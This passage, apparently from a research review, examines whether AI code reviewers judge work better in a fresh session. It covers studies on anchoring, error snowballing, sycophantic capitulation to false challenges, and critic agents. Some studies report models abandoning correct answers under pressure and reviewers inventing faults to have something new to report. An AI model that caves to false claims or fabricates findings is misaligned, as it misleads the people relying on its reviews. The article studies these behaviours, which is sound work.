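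Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, also found no sign of human-style escalation. Seven models from four developers all showed a slight tendency in the opposite direction, but the study had only five test items for escalation, too few to establish a reversal.

Barkett and colleagues did find escalation in two more elaborate set-ups. When two copies of the model discussed the decision as equals, they escalated in 99.2% of runs, compared with 46.2% when one copy decided and the other advised. But the study's published figures are inconsistent. The average share going to the consumer division is given as 46.2% in one group and 99.2% in the other, identical to the escalation rates, while the overall average is given as 48.7%. Since the groups are almost equal in size, the overall average should be about 73%. Until someone resolves this, the 99.2% is poor evidence that discussion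 between models causes escalation.

In the other set-up, the model played a finance executive who had championed a declining division for more than twenty years. The executive held stock options tied to the division, was going through a divorce and had a child's college fees to pay. The model gave the division an average of 69% of a $50 million budget. This set-up had no comparison version without the personal details. The model had also made no earlier decision, because it was responding to a single prompt in a new session.

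The strongest apparent attachment in these studies came from a role described in the prompt, so a new session would not remove it. A developer who starts a fresh-context reviewer with "you are the engineer who designed this date library" could introduce the bias that the new session was meant to avoid.

### Errors that lead to more errors

An earlier answer can also give the model something false to build on. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT and GPT-4 yes-or-no questions that need several steps of work, such as whether 9677 is prime. The models nearly always began with "Yes" or "No" and then explained. GPT-4 said that 9677 was not prime and justified this with the false equation 13 × 745 = 9677. When asked in a new session whether 13 divides 9677, it correctly said no.

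Across three sets of 500 questions, ChatGPT recognised 67% of its own false supporting claims in a new session, and GPT-4 recognised 87%. This is weaker evidence for fresh-context review than it may seem, because the new session was given a single claim to check, whereas a reviewer normally has to find the faulty claim first. Every claim in the test was also false, so a model that tended to answer no would have scored well even if it couldn't tell true claims from false ones.

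Asking the models to think step by step before answering greatly reduced the errors, and both models solved one of the three sets perfectly. The original errors therefore depended heavily on the models having to answer before reasoning. When GPT-4 still got an answer wrong, its reasoning contained a snowballed error about 95% of the time.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, separated this problem from length more carefully. They gave models a list of words, each with a number attached. In each turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Even if a model stays 99% accurate at each step, its chance of a perfect run is 0.99ⁿ after *n* steps, which drops below half at 69 steps. To detect a decline in accuracy at each step, the researchers scored each addition separately, counting it as correct if the model added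 the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong.

They then replaced the model's earlier answers with either all correct totals or a chosen share of wrong ones, and measured accuracy at turn 100. When the history is all correct, any drop in accuracy since the first turn must come from length. Any further drop as the share of errors rises must come from the errors, because the length stays the same.

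Performance declined both as the history grew longer and when it contained errors. Larger models coped better with length, and models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect at turn 100 when their history was correct. Larger size did not prevent the decline caused by errors in the history. Sinha and colleagues call this effect self-conditioning, and suggest that a model trained to continue text in the most likely way will continue a record full of mistakes with more mistakes.

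This is closer to imitating earlier errors than defending them. The model becomes less accurate on the next task, and the score doesn't depend on whether the old total was right. A coding session with many failed attempts might therefore lead the model to carelessly review any function, whoever wrote it. Errors in a user turn might have the same effect, but the experiment placed all the errors in the model's own turns.

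Reasoning before each answer removed self-conditioning in the Qwen3 models, even when every earlier total was wrong. The researchers found that the models' reasoning didn't refer back to their previous answers, which may be why. Asking models to verify their previous total at each turn, and recalculate it if necessary, worked less well. This helped Gemma 3 models early on, but the extra text filled their context sooner and accuracy then collapsed. The Qwen3 reasoning models barely benefited, and sometimes made new arithmetic errors while checking.

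Keeping only the most recent turns helped, which supports trimming the context. But a running total requires only the last total and the next number, while a review of the date function may depend on a remark about Saturdays from fifty turns ago.

### Replacing old replies with filler

In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison on real conversations. In one example, a user asks for code that uses UMAP, a method for plotting complex data, and later asks for a different method, t-SNE. The model carries a UMAP setting from its earlier reply into the new code, which causes a bug. When that reply is left out of the context, the model writes correct code.

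The researchers had GPT-5.2 answer 729 turns of such conversations, and another model flagged 104 of the answers for carrying over something unwanted from an earlier reply. For 96 of these, they replaced all the earlier assistant turns with Wikipedia passages or random code of the same length, and none of the new answers had the problem.

So the length of the history alone did not produce these errors. The 96 to 0 result is less surprising than it may seem, because a model can't carry over a UMAP setting that is no longer in the history. It also doesn't show that long histories are harmless, since the test looked only for carried-over content and not for carelessness in general. The earlier replies came from stored ChatGPT conversations, so GPT-5.2 was relying on text it hadn't written, though it seems to have treated that text as its own. In one conversation, after seeing the filler, it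 apologised that "something clearly went wrong in my earlier replies".

Their other comparisons suggest a compromise between continuing an old session and starting a new one. Replacing each earlier reply with a one-sentence summary often gave better answers than keeping the full text. Deleting all the model's replies but keeping the user's messages lowered quality modestly, while deleting the whole history lowered it substantially. For the date function, this favours giving the reviewer the user's requests but not the agent's comments on its own work, although these conversations involved answering requests rather than reviewing code.

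### Fewer self-checks in a longer context

Context length may also have a separate effect. In *Reasoning Shift*, Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026) gave five reasoning models Olympiad maths problems, either alone or after a long passage of Shakespeare. The extra text lowered accuracy in all five models, by 2.5 to 9.8 percentage points. The models also reasoned less. Qwen3.5-27B averaged 28,771 reasoning tokens per problem without the passage and 16,415 with it.

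Most of the missing reasoning came after the model's first candidate answer, when a model would normally check its result. On a set of easier problems, Qwen3-32B's reasoning was 12% shorter up to that answer and 36% shorter after it.

Perhaps the reasoning itself had taken a different course and left less to check. The researchers ruled this out with a resampling test:

1. They collected reasoning that the model had written with the unrelated text in its context.
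2. They cut the last 64 tokens, so that each piece of reasoning stopped just before its end.
3. They put the same unfinished reasoning into different contexts, one with only the problem and others with varying amounts of unrelated text before it.
4. They let the model write 64 new tokens, and recorded whether it stopped reasoning or used words that often introduce a check.

The table gives the share of continuations that contained each item.

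| Unrelated text before the problem | End of reasoning | "Wait" | "Alternatively" | "Maybe" | "But" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | 11% | 17% | 23% | 46% |
| 128 tokens | 26% | 10% | 11% | 17% | 38% |
| 16,000 tokens | 46% | 5% | 5% | 9% | 20% |

The model had done identical work up to the cut, so the quality of that work can't explain why it stopped more often. Attachment to that work can't explain it either, because the only difference was text unrelated to the problem or to any choice the model had made. Earlier turns about unrelated problems had a similar effect. A new session could therefore make a model check more thoroughly even if the model had no tendency to defend its work.

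The unfinished reasoning all came from long contexts, but a related test makes it less likely that moving it to a short one disrupted the model. The researchers asked the model to rate its confidence in partial solutions, including some that it had written with no extra text. It gave its highest rating to 62% of those when it saw them with only the problem, and to 90% when 16,000 tokens of unrelated text came first.

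Telling the model to check its work did not fully make up for the extra text. Rodionov and colleagues took reasoning that the model had written after the Shakespeare passage, added an instruction at the end to check everything again, and let the model continue with the passage either kept or removed. On 400 problems, Gemma 4 31B scored 68.3% with the passage and 71.8% without it, a difference of about 14 problems. Qwen3.5-27B scored 68.5% and 69.3%, a difference of about 3 problems that could easily be chance.

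Rodionov and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test realistic agent work. Unlike Shakespeare, most of the text in a real coding session relates to the task, and some of it helps. A fresh reviewer that opens dozens of files would also lose the benefit of a short context.

### Anchors in the request

Some influences on judgement depend on neither authorship nor length. Kraishan studied anchoring, in which an irrelevant number pulls an estimate towards itself. Each test item was a management decision, with and without such a number, and models answered on a scale of numbered options. Kraishan measured the bias as

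*s* = (average answer with the anchor − average answer without it) / (number of options − 1)

with the sign set so that a positive *s* is a move in the direction people usually go. The average for anchoring was 0.163, or about 1.6 steps on an 11-point scale. It was positive in all seven models.

More deliberation didn't reduce anchoring, but the models used much less reasoning than the 8,192 tokens that Kraishan's highest limit allowed. GPT-5.1 averaged under 120 tokens whatever the limit, Claude Haiku 4.5 at most 620, and the two open reasoning models around 1,300 to 1,600. Longer deliberation might therefore still help. Telling the models to restate every number before answering lowered anchoring on all five items, but only by 0.015 on average, and five items are too few to be sure the reduction is real.

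A review request can anchor a new reviewer to an earlier judgement. If a developer mentions that the first session rated the function 9 out of 10, the new reviewer may start from that number, even though it has no earlier rating of its own to defend.

### Giving in to criticism

Models also have the opposite problem, which is that they abandon correct answers when someone challenges them. Kumaran and colleagues found it in the same experiment in which Gemma clung to its visible answers. If a model's confidence in its answer is *p*, and an adviser who is right with probability *q* picks the other option, Bayes' rule gives a new confidence of

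*p*(1 − *q*) / [*p*(1 − *q*) + (1 − *p*)*q*]

If a model is 80% confident in its answer and an adviser who is 70% accurate disagrees, its confidence should fall to about 63% (0.24/0.38), and it should keep its answer. When Gemma's first answer was hidden, disagreement lowered its confidence by about 2.6 times the correct amount on average. In this example, that would be a drop of about 43 points instead of 17, leaving the model 37% confident in its answer and favouring the other option. Advice that agreed with Gemma had close to the correct effect.

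Some of the advice came from an adviser that was right half the time on two-option questions, which is no better than guessing. Gemma still usually switched to that adviser's answer when its confidence in its own answer was below 77%.

Tests of open conversation find the same weakness, to very different degrees. Aamir (2026), in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, challenged two models with under two billion parameters on trivia questions. When challenged, the models replaced 42% and 43% of their right answers with wrong ones, and corrected only about 13% of their wrong answers. At those rates, challenging every answer would raise accuracy only if fewer than about 24% of the first answers were right. Stronger models do better but still abandon some correct judgements. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that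 "Are you sure?" changed 4% to 11% of answers, and that OpenAI's o3 gave up correct judgements in 18% of trials when users made false counter-claims.

*The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026) describes reasoning models whose written reasoning stays correct through repeated challenges while the final answer changes to a wrong one. So an agent might reason correctly that Saturday is 5 and still accept a reviewer's claim that it is 6.

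Making a model more stubborn isn't a remedy either, because it may then reject good corrections too. *Geometric Parrots* (2026) tested models on questions about images. Gemini 3.8 Flash was the least likely to accept both false claims and valid corrections. Grok 4.6 resisted false claims about as well but accepted considerably more corrections. *Room to Reconsider* (2026), which covers models with up to 8 billion parameters, found that resistance to false claims and resistance to corrections rose and fell together when replies had to be short, but not when the models had room to reason.

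If a fresh reviewer sends its findings back to the session that wrote the date function, that session may accept a false finding just because it sounds like criticism. A developer could measure this by adding a few findings known to be wrong to the report and counting how many the agent acts on.

### Whether "motivated" is the right word

Models often approve their own work when nobody objects and abandon it when somebody does. This is hard to explain as protectiveness, which should make them resist criticism. Kumaran and colleagues propose two separate mechanisms, a boost in confidence from seeing one's own answer and an overreaction to disagreement. When Gemma could see its answer and an adviser disagreed, the two effects largely cancelled out, leaving its confidence about 9 points too high. When its answer was hidden, only the overreaction to disagreement remained, and its confidence was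 30 points too low.

Removing a model's earlier answer may leave the reviewer more easily swayed by any opinion in the request, so it doesn't guarantee balanced judgement.

"Motivated defence" can still describe the milder verdicts a session gives its own work, but as an explanation it fits Gemma's preference for answers it took to be its own better than it fits the other results. A model can imitate earlier errors or be swayed by an irrelevant number without having any stake in the outcome, and self-checking dropped when the added text was a play. All of these effects could occur together in a long coding session, so a milder verdict from it would not show how much came from commitment to the work. To find out, a developer could present the date function to the reviewer as its own work or as someone else's, each with and without several thousand tokens of unrelated text, and compare the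 four sets of verdicts.

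## Trials of same-session against fresh-session review

A direct trial of fresh-context review would have a model review the same work in the session where it wrote it and in a new session, with the same instructions and information both times. Very few researchers have run a trial like this. The first close attempt, in 2023, tested fact-checking rather than code review.

### Checking a draft without looking at it

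Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023), in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, had a model check its own answers in four steps:

1. The model drafts an answer, such as a list of politicians born in New York.
2. It reads the draft and writes questions that would test it, such as where Hillary Clinton was born.
3. It answers those questions.
4. It writes a final answer, using the draft and the results of the check.

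The researchers varied the third step. In the joint version, the model wrote the questions and their answers together, with the draft in its context. In the two-step version, it answered the questions in a new prompt that contained only the questions. In the factored version, it answered each question in a separate prompt, so it couldn't see the draft or its other answers. The model was Llama 65B, and it had no search engine or other tools.

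| Task and measure | No check | Joint (draft in view) | Two-step (draft hidden) | Factored (draft hidden) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lists of people by profession and birthplace, precision | 17% | 29% | 36% | 32% |
| Lists from Wikipedia categories, precision | 12% | 15% | 21% | 22% |
| Questions with several answers, F1 | 39% | 46% | not tested | 48% |
| Biographies, factual accuracy score | 55.9 | 60.8 | not tested | 63.7 |

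Hiding the draft helped on every task, but by varying amounts. On the first, checking with the draft in view raised precision by 12 points, and hiding it added another 3 or 7 points. On the Wikipedia categories, most of the gain came from hiding the draft. On the biographies, the most helpful change was an extra prompt that had the model compare each answer with the draft and look for contradictions, which raised the score from 63.7 to 71.4. The best version therefore hid the draft while the model recalled the facts and showed it again for the comparison.

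Some of the gain in precision came from deleting names. On the first task, the two-step version cut wrong names from 2.95 to 0.68 per list, but it also cut right ones from 0.59 to 0.38. Only about 17% of the names in the drafts were right, while the model answered about 70% of the checking questions correctly. Saying where a given person was born is easier than thinking of people born in a given city, so this gap doesn't measure the harm done by seeing the draft.

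Open questions also worked better than yes-or-no questions, with 22% precision against 19% on the Wikipedia categories when the draft was hidden. In a few examples, ChatGPT tended to agree with whatever fact a yes-or-no question contained. For the date function, "What does `weekday()` return for a Saturday?" is probably a better question than "Is `weekday() >= 6` the right test for a weekend?", even in a new session.

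Developers have since applied the idea to agents. *Apodex 1.1* (2026), a report on a team of AI agents, calls separate contexts essential because a verifier that inherits the whole record is easily anchored by the same assumptions. It also warns that separation isn't enough, because a verifier that solves the whole problem again can introduce its own errors. Apodex's verifiers check narrow claims instead.

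### Cross-Context Review

Song compared self-review and fresh-context review on whole pieces of work. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote ten pieces of Python code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts, all in Korean. In separate sessions, the same model planted five errors in each: a false fact, a contradiction, something that would fail in practice, something a reader could misunderstand, and an omission. It then reviewed every piece three times under each of four conditions, for a total of 360 reviews. The table gives the revised results.

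| Reviewer | What it could see | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh session | The work | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
| Same session, one review | The original conversation and the work | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% |
| Subagent | The request and the work | 27.4% | 21.8% | 23.8% |
| Same session, second review | The original conversation, the work and the first review | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% |

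The first version of the paper reported an F1 of 24.6% for the single same-session review and a significantly higher score for the fresh session (p = 0.008). Song later checked the records and found that in one of the three same-session runs, 92% of the error descriptions appeared word for word in the script that had written the result files. Song could not confirm that these descriptions were the model's unedited output, so Song excluded the run.

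Without it, the fresh session's lead shrank from 4.0 points to 1.5 (p = 0.26). If the two kinds of review were equally good, a gap at least that large would occur about a quarter of the time. After correction for the number of comparisons, the lead over the subagent wasn't significant either (p = 0.23). Only the lead over the second same-session review was significant (p = 0.011).

The excluded run was one problem, and another was that the original test used only the first run of each condition. The F1 scores for all three runs look very different from one another.

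| Run | Fresh session | Same session, one review | Subagent | Same session, second review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.2% | 25.7% | 23.8% | 18.7% |
| 2 | 25.0% | 28.6% | 20.8% | 22.5% |
| 3 | 23.7% | 19.4% (excluded) | 26.9% | 23.9% |

The fresh session ranked first only in run 1. It ranked below the single same-session review in run 2, and below both the subagent and the second same-session review in run 3. Contrary to these results, the first version of the paper reported the same ranking in all three runs. The fresh reviewers matched 56, 37 and 29 of the 150 planted errors in the three runs, so chance variation between runs was much larger than the 1.5-point difference between the conditions.

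Other figures from the first version include the doubtful run, such as the finding that the fresh session caught 40% of critical errors and self-review caught 29%. In the revised averages, the same-session reviewer found slightly more of the planted errors, but the fresh reviewer had a slightly higher F1 because it raised fewer false alarms.

The two kinds of review also found much the same errors. On average, two fresh reviews of the same piece shared 52% of the errors that either one found, while a fresh review and a same-session review shared 60%. If same-session reviews tended to miss a particular set of errors that fresh reviews could catch, the second figure should have been lower than the first.

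### The one difference that held

Song took the poor result of the second same-session review as proof that repetition doesn't explain the advantage of a fresh session. But the instructions for that review were to focus on parts the model had not pointed out before. A model that followed them would leave out errors it had already found, and the score seems to count only the list from the second review.

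Counted together, however, the two same-session reviews found about as many errors as two fresh reviews. In run 1, the same-session pair matched 53 of the 150 errors (35.3%), while pairs of fresh reviews matched between 30.0% and 42.7%, depending on which runs Song paired. The remaining difference between the fresh review and the second same-session review comes almost entirely from run 1, where the fresh review led by 18.5 points. In the other two runs, it was 2.5 points ahead and 0.2 points behind.

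### What the same-session reviewer had in its context

It is unclear how much of the original session the same-session reviewers could see. Song says that all reviews ran through Claude Code's tool for starting subagents, and that each subagent had its own context with nothing carried over. Yet the same-session reviewers were supposed to have the full history, which would be possible only if someone copied it into their contexts. Song did not record the prompts these sessions received, and the surviving files for all four conditions contain no raw model output.

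The history was probably short in any case, because the model wrote the 30 pieces from fixed prompts. A conversation may have contained little more than one request and one reply, without most of what is supposed to bias a reviewer in a real coding session, such as plans, rejected alternatives and repeated statements that the code works. A long session might therefore harm review more than this experiment could detect.

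Another difficulty is that the original session would have contained the correct version of the date function, with `>= 5`, because a separate session introduced the error, `>= 6`, later. A reviewer with the true history could have compared the two versions. If Song instead rebuilt the history with the faulty version in the model's turn, the test resembles the turn-label experiments, where an error the model didn't make is presented to it as its own.

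Either way, the model had never decided on `>= 6`, so it had no earlier decision to defend. Planting the error could therefore make the benefit of a fresh session look too small. It could also make the benefit look too large, because the experiment didn't require the model to hold a mistaken belief about Python. Real errors more often come from such beliefs, which a new session would share.

### How the scores depend on the matching program

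A program decided whether each finding matched a planted error. It gave each possible match a score of

*L* + 4*K* + *T*

where *L* is 3 if the finding names the same line as the error and 1 if it names a line within five lines of it. *K* is the share of the error's keywords that appear in the finding, and *T* is 1 if the finding gives the right type of error. A score of 2 or more counted as a match.

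Naming the right line is enough to get credit for finding a bug. For example, a reviewer who complains that the line with `>= 6` needs a comment gets credit for finding the Saturday bug. Without a line number, even a correct explanation gets credit only if it uses at least half of the keywords, or a quarter if it also gives the right type of error. Song did not check the matches by hand.

The keywords were Korean, but some of the reviews were in English. Song originally said that the fresh session and the subagent wrote in English and the same-session reviewers in Korean, and argued that writing in English couldn't explain the fresh session's success because the subagent scored poorly. Song later reported that, in run 1, 20 of the 30 fresh reviews were in English while the other conditions' reviews were mostly in Korean, so the subagent's poor score no longer supports that argument. The model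 may reason better in English, but English findings are also less likely to match Korean keywords, so the direction of the resulting bias is unknown.

### Whether the reviewer should see the request

The subagent is a fairer comparison for the same-session reviewer than the fresh session, which never saw the request. The subagent scored 3.3 points lower than the same-session reviewer, so a new session showed no advantage when both reviewers had the requirements.

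Comparing the subagent with the fresh session shows what happened when a new reviewer lost the request. F1 rose from 23.8% to 28.6%, although this difference wasn't significant and went the other way in run 3. Song at first concluded that even helpful information about the user's aims anchors the reviewer. Reviewers from other developers give only weak support for this:

| Reviewer | F1 with the request | F1 without it | Change if failed sessions count as zero |
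|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 32.3% | 32.1% | +0.9 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 26.8% | 29.0% | +2.2 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24.0% | 27.0% | +0.9 points |

All three models found more of the planted errors without the request, but their precision fell by about a point. Song did not test these changes for significance. Perhaps a reviewer that has the request concentrates on checking the work against the instructions and looks less widely for faults.

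The scoring also captures little of the benefit a reviewer could get from seeing the user's request. If the work ignores something the user asked for, a reviewer who notices gets no credit unless that omission was one of the five planted errors. In ordinary use, such omissions may be the most important errors to catch. The gains from leaving out the request were too small and uneven to justify withholding it. A developer can give the reviewer the requirements but leave out the writer's reasoning and claims that the code works.

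### Reviewing more than once

*More Rounds, More Noise* (Song, 2026) tested whether a second fresh review would find what the first missed, using the same 30 pieces and the same model. After the first fresh review, a second reviewer, also in a new session, received either the work alone, the work with questions that followed from the first review, or the work with those questions and an author's answers. The "author" was another new session that saw only the work and the questions. The score included findings from both rounds.

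| Reviews | Real errors found, out of 5 | False positives | Repeated findings | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 2.64 | 5.23 | 1.43 | 29.7% | 52.9% | 37.6% |
| Two, with questions | 2.96 | 9.17 | 3.27 | 19.7% | 59.1% | 29.3% |
| Two, with questions and answers | 3.03 | 8.47 | 3.70 | 20.4% | 60.7% | 30.3% |
| Two, independent | 3.10 | 9.70 | 5.60 | 16.8% | 62.0% | 26.3% |

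A second review with questions and answers increased false positives by 62%. It also found more real errors, although Song later described the study as showing no improvement in recall. Each additional real error came with about nine false positives. Song suggests that a reviewer required to report something new will invent faults once it has no easy ones left to report. Some reviewers in the pilot also started criticising the author's answers instead of the work.

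The scoring makes independent reviews look worse than they are. If two reviewers find the same error, the second report lowers precision, although a developer would lose little by reading it twice. If repeats are ignored, the average counts imply an F1 of about 41% for one review and 35% for two independent ones. This roughly halves the gap, but the second review still adds noise. The best reported F1, 39.3%, came from accepting only findings that appeared in at least two of three separate fresh reviews. That was less than two points above a single review and required three times as many reviews.

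These results also weaken Song's explanation of the first experiment. A second review in the same session had lower precision, which Song took as evidence that the old context hurts review. But precision also fell here, where every review ran in a new session, so repetition can lower precision even when the reviewer can't see how the work was written.

The single fresh review had an F1 of 37.6% here, up from 28.6% in the first experiment. Song attributes the increase to a new matching program that handles Korean word endings better, rather than to better reviews. If so, the new scoring raised F1 by nine points, six times the revised difference between fresh and same-session review.

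### Errors that agents really made

Trials with real errors are even rarer. The largest is *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* by Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026); a harness is the software that runs an agent. They tested seven coding models on about 30 tasks from each of two benchmarks, Terminal-Bench and SWE-bench Verified. In some conditions, when an agent was about to finish, a message in the same session asked it to check its work or told it to keep going. In others, a critic in a fresh context ran its own checks and sent any objections to the agent, which made the repairs. The benchmarks' own tests then scored the final work, so the study measured more than whether a reviewer found faults.

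Without any added check, the models solved an average of 55.1% of the Terminal-Bench tasks and 70.9% of the SWE-bench tasks. The table gives the change in percentage points for some conditions. In the "requirements" conditions, the critic worked from the task's requirements. In the "claims" conditions, it also tried to find and disprove the agent's assumptions and claims.

| Added check | Terminal-Bench | SWE-bench |
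|---|---|---|
| Same session: reread the changes | +0.7 | +0.5 |
| Same session: run the work and check the output | +2.6 | −0.5 |
| Same session: told that the work is not complete, with time reserved for repairs | +6.0 | +6.2 |
| Fresh critic: requirements, sees the changes | +6.9 | +6.6 |
| Fresh critic: requirements, also sees the agent's record | +9.5 | +3.9 |
| Fresh critic: claims, sees the changes | +5.9 | +5.1 |
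| Fresh critic: claims, also sees the agent's record | +8.4 | +6.1 |

The fresh critics generally did better than the same-session checks. In one task, an agent translated a COBOL program into Python, and its own comparisons all passed. The fresh critic tried a withdrawal larger than the balance and found that the Python version wrote a minus sign, which the COBOL format leaves out. The agent reproduced the bug, fixed it and passed the official tests.

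But the critic was always Qwen3.7-Plus, a different model from any of the seven agents, so the gains can't be attributed to fresh context alone. The critic was also instructed to list every requirement, test each one by running the work and try to prove the agent wrong, while the agents' instructions for the same-session checks were far less detailed. *VeriHarness* (2026) explains how a verifier can improve on a writer with the same weights because it has a narrower job and gathers new evidence. A narrower job or new evidence could also help an agent that checks its work in its original session, if it received the critic's instructions.

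Same-session review worked better than the argument for a clean context would suggest. On SWE-bench, telling an agent that its work was incomplete, whether or not this was true, did almost as well as the best fresh critic. Agents could evidently fix some of their errors with the full session still in context, once they were stopped from finishing. However, conditions that rejected the work cost about 1.5 to 1.8 times as much as no added check, while a fresh critic and the repairs that followed cost at most 1.25 times as much. Results also differed widely between models. Kimi-K2.7-Code gained 14 to 21 points on SWE-bench from fresh critics and little from same-session checks, while GLM-5.2 gained most when told to keep working.

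Zhang and colleagues also tested the writer's record separately from the session by giving some fresh critics the agent's reasoning, messages and actions. On coding tasks, these critics did better than those without the record in three of four comparisons and worse in the other. They should have done worse if reading the record made them defend the work. On a third set of tasks, which involved games and other visual work, human raters preferred the results from critics that hadn't seen the record. The instructions warned critics not to trust what the agent said, which may have kept them from defending its work, and the record came from another model. Even so, the coding results show that seeing the record doesn't always make a reviewer worse.

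Every critic could see the task, so the trial doesn't show how critics would have done without it. Extra rounds of review helped, unlike in Song's study. Accuracy on Terminal-Bench was 62.7% after one review, 65.6% after two successive rounds and 66.1% after four. Scoring may explain the difference. Song counted each false alarm against the reviewer, whereas an agent that can run its code can discard a false alarm, though doing so takes some time.

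Other trials with real errors include only one of the two kinds of review. In *From Verification Failures to Reusable Guidance for Coding Agents* (2026), Claude reviewed its own code changes with the original messages still in context. It solved 33 of 44 selected tasks before an ordinary review and 32 after, but no fresh session reviewed the same changes. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026) reports opposite outcomes for two models that reviewed their own drafts.

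A trial on real errors, with the same model, instructions and requirements in both sessions, is still missing. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) expresses its importance in a formula. If an agent fails at a step with probability *e*, and a retry fails with probability *e*ᵣ, a check lowers the failure rate by

*q* × *e* × (1 − *e*ᵣ)

where *q* is the share of failures that the check catches, after allowing for mistakes that the writer and the checker have in common. Suppose both failure rates are 20%. A check that catches half the failures removes 8 percentage points of failure, and one that catches 30% removes 4.8. The paper supposes that *q* is higher for a fresh reviewer than for self-review, and leaves it to experiments to find out by how much.

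## What fresh reviewers still miss and wrongly flag

A reviewer in a new session has no record of earlier decisions to defend, but it may still miss a bug because it shares a mistaken belief with the writer or because the bug is hard to find. It may also flag correct work because it was asked to find faults, or accept a false claim in the request.

### Contest programs reviewed without running them

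*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* tested reviewers on 116 medium and hard programming contest problems, published too late to be in the models' training data. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each wrote a program for every problem, then reviewed their own drafts and each other's. The reviewer saw the problem and the draft but couldn't run code. It had to return a complete program, either the unchanged draft or a corrected version, which was then scored on hidden tests.

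| Writer | Drafts that passed | After review by GPT-5.5 | After review by Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 84.5% (21 fixed, 6 broken) | 89.7% (26 fixed, 5 broken) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 82.8% (3 fixed, 13 broken) | 91.4% (3 fixed, 3 broken) |

GPT-5.5 fixed 21 of its own 33 failing drafts, so a reviewer can be useful even when it has the same weights as the writer. Claude fixed only three of its ten failing drafts and broke three that had passed, so the number of passing drafts stayed the same, although its review cost 72% more.

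GPT-5.5 also fixed only three of those ten drafts, so Claude's result may be due to hard problems rather than blind spots that it carried into the new session. Claude had spent more than twice as long on each draft as GPT-5.5 (86 seconds against 38), and the researchers suggest that it had already caught most of what a reviewer could find by reading.

The results favour having Claude review GPT-5.5's drafts over the reverse, but this may be because Claude was much the stronger programmer on these problems. A strong reviewer can replace a bad draft with its own solution, while a reviewer that can't solve a problem may not recognise a correct solution to it. At least 23 of Claude's passing drafts solved problems that GPT-5.5 had failed when working alone, which could explain why GPT-5.5 broke 12% of Claude's passing drafts but only 7% of its own. GPT-5.5 might also be more likely to accept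 programs that resemble what it would write. Separating these explanations would require testing two models of equal strength but different training.

Some of the damage may come from the instructions. Every reviewer had to return a whole program, so rewriting was as easy as approving. In one case, GPT-5.5 replaced a working method for tracking a median with one that failed the tests. The researchers propose asking the reviewer to decide whether to change anything before it writes any code.

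### What a second reviewer adds

Two reviewers that share blind spots should together find fewer errors than their separate scores suggest. Song tested this with the 150 planted errors from the Cross-Context Review experiment, using reviewers that saw only the work, not the original request. Two fresh reviews by Claude Opus 4.6, the model that wrote the work, together found 42.7% of the errors, while one fresh review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7%.

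Claude's average recall was 27.1%. If two such reviews were independent, they would together find

1 − (1 − 0.271)² ≈ 47%

of the errors, slightly more than the 42.7% that Song measured. The real shortfall was larger, because this pair included Claude's best run, which found 56 errors. The other two runs found 37 and 29. Independent reviews at those rates would have found 53% or 49%, depending on which run completed the pair.

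A shortfall like this doesn't prove that the reviewers share a mistaken belief, because it also appears whenever some errors are harder to find than others. Suppose a single review finds each error with probability *p*, and *p* varies from error to error. Two reviews that don't influence each other will find, on average,

1 − (1 − mean of *p*)² − variance of *p*

If half the errors have a 50% chance of being found and the other half 4.2%, the mean is still 27.1%, but the variance is 0.052, and the total found by the two reviews drops to about 42% because both find mostly the easy errors. For two different models, the covariance of their detection rates replaces the variance, and it is high when the same errors are easy for both.

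By this measure, Claude and GPT-5.4 were hardly more independent than two sessions of Claude. Their separate recalls were 37.3% and 42.7%, which would combine to 64% if the reviews were independent. Together they found 56.7% of the errors, about 7 points less. The two Claude reviews fell short by 7 or 10 points. Much of the mixed pair's advantage came from GPT-5.4's own recall, since it found as many errors alone as the two Claude reviews did together.

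Song's comparison with two GPT-5.4 reviews suggests the same. On the 29 pieces of work with no failed sessions, the GPT-5.4 pair found 52.4% of the errors and the mixed pair found 56.6%. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 2.1 points in favour of the GPT-5.4 pair to 10.3 points in favour of the mixed pair. A developer who gets better results from a second company's model may therefore be benefiting from a better reviewer rather than from the differences between the models.

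Song also looked at real errors in answers by GPT-4 and Llama 2, using published results from an earlier benchmark. Adding a review by a different model, Claude 3 Opus, caught 0.5 percentage points more of the faulty answers than adding a second review by the first reviewer's model, a difference that could easily be chance. These models are old, and the two same-model reviews used different prompts, so this is weak evidence about current reviewers.

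Other evidence also casts doubt on whether models from different companies fail independently. Song cites an analysis by Kim and colleagues (2025) of more than 350 models, mostly on multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. More accurate models also had more similar errors, so the overlap may grow as models improve.

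In single reviews, fresh Claude sessions found 48% of the false facts but only 19% of the omissions and 13% of the problems that would appear in real use. GPT-5.4 found only 21% of the omissions, even when it could see the original request. Adding a third company's model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, raised the share of errors found from 56.7% to only 58.0%, so the three models together still missed 63 of the 150 errors.

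### Bugs in real projects

Planted errors may be easier or harder to find than the ones programmers make. For *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) collected 1,000 changes to open-source projects, each containing a bug that people had confirmed and fixed. The reviewing agents could search the whole project and run code, and nobody told them a bug was present. The best agent, running Claude Opus 5, pointed out the bug in one of its five most important comments for 71.9% of the changes.

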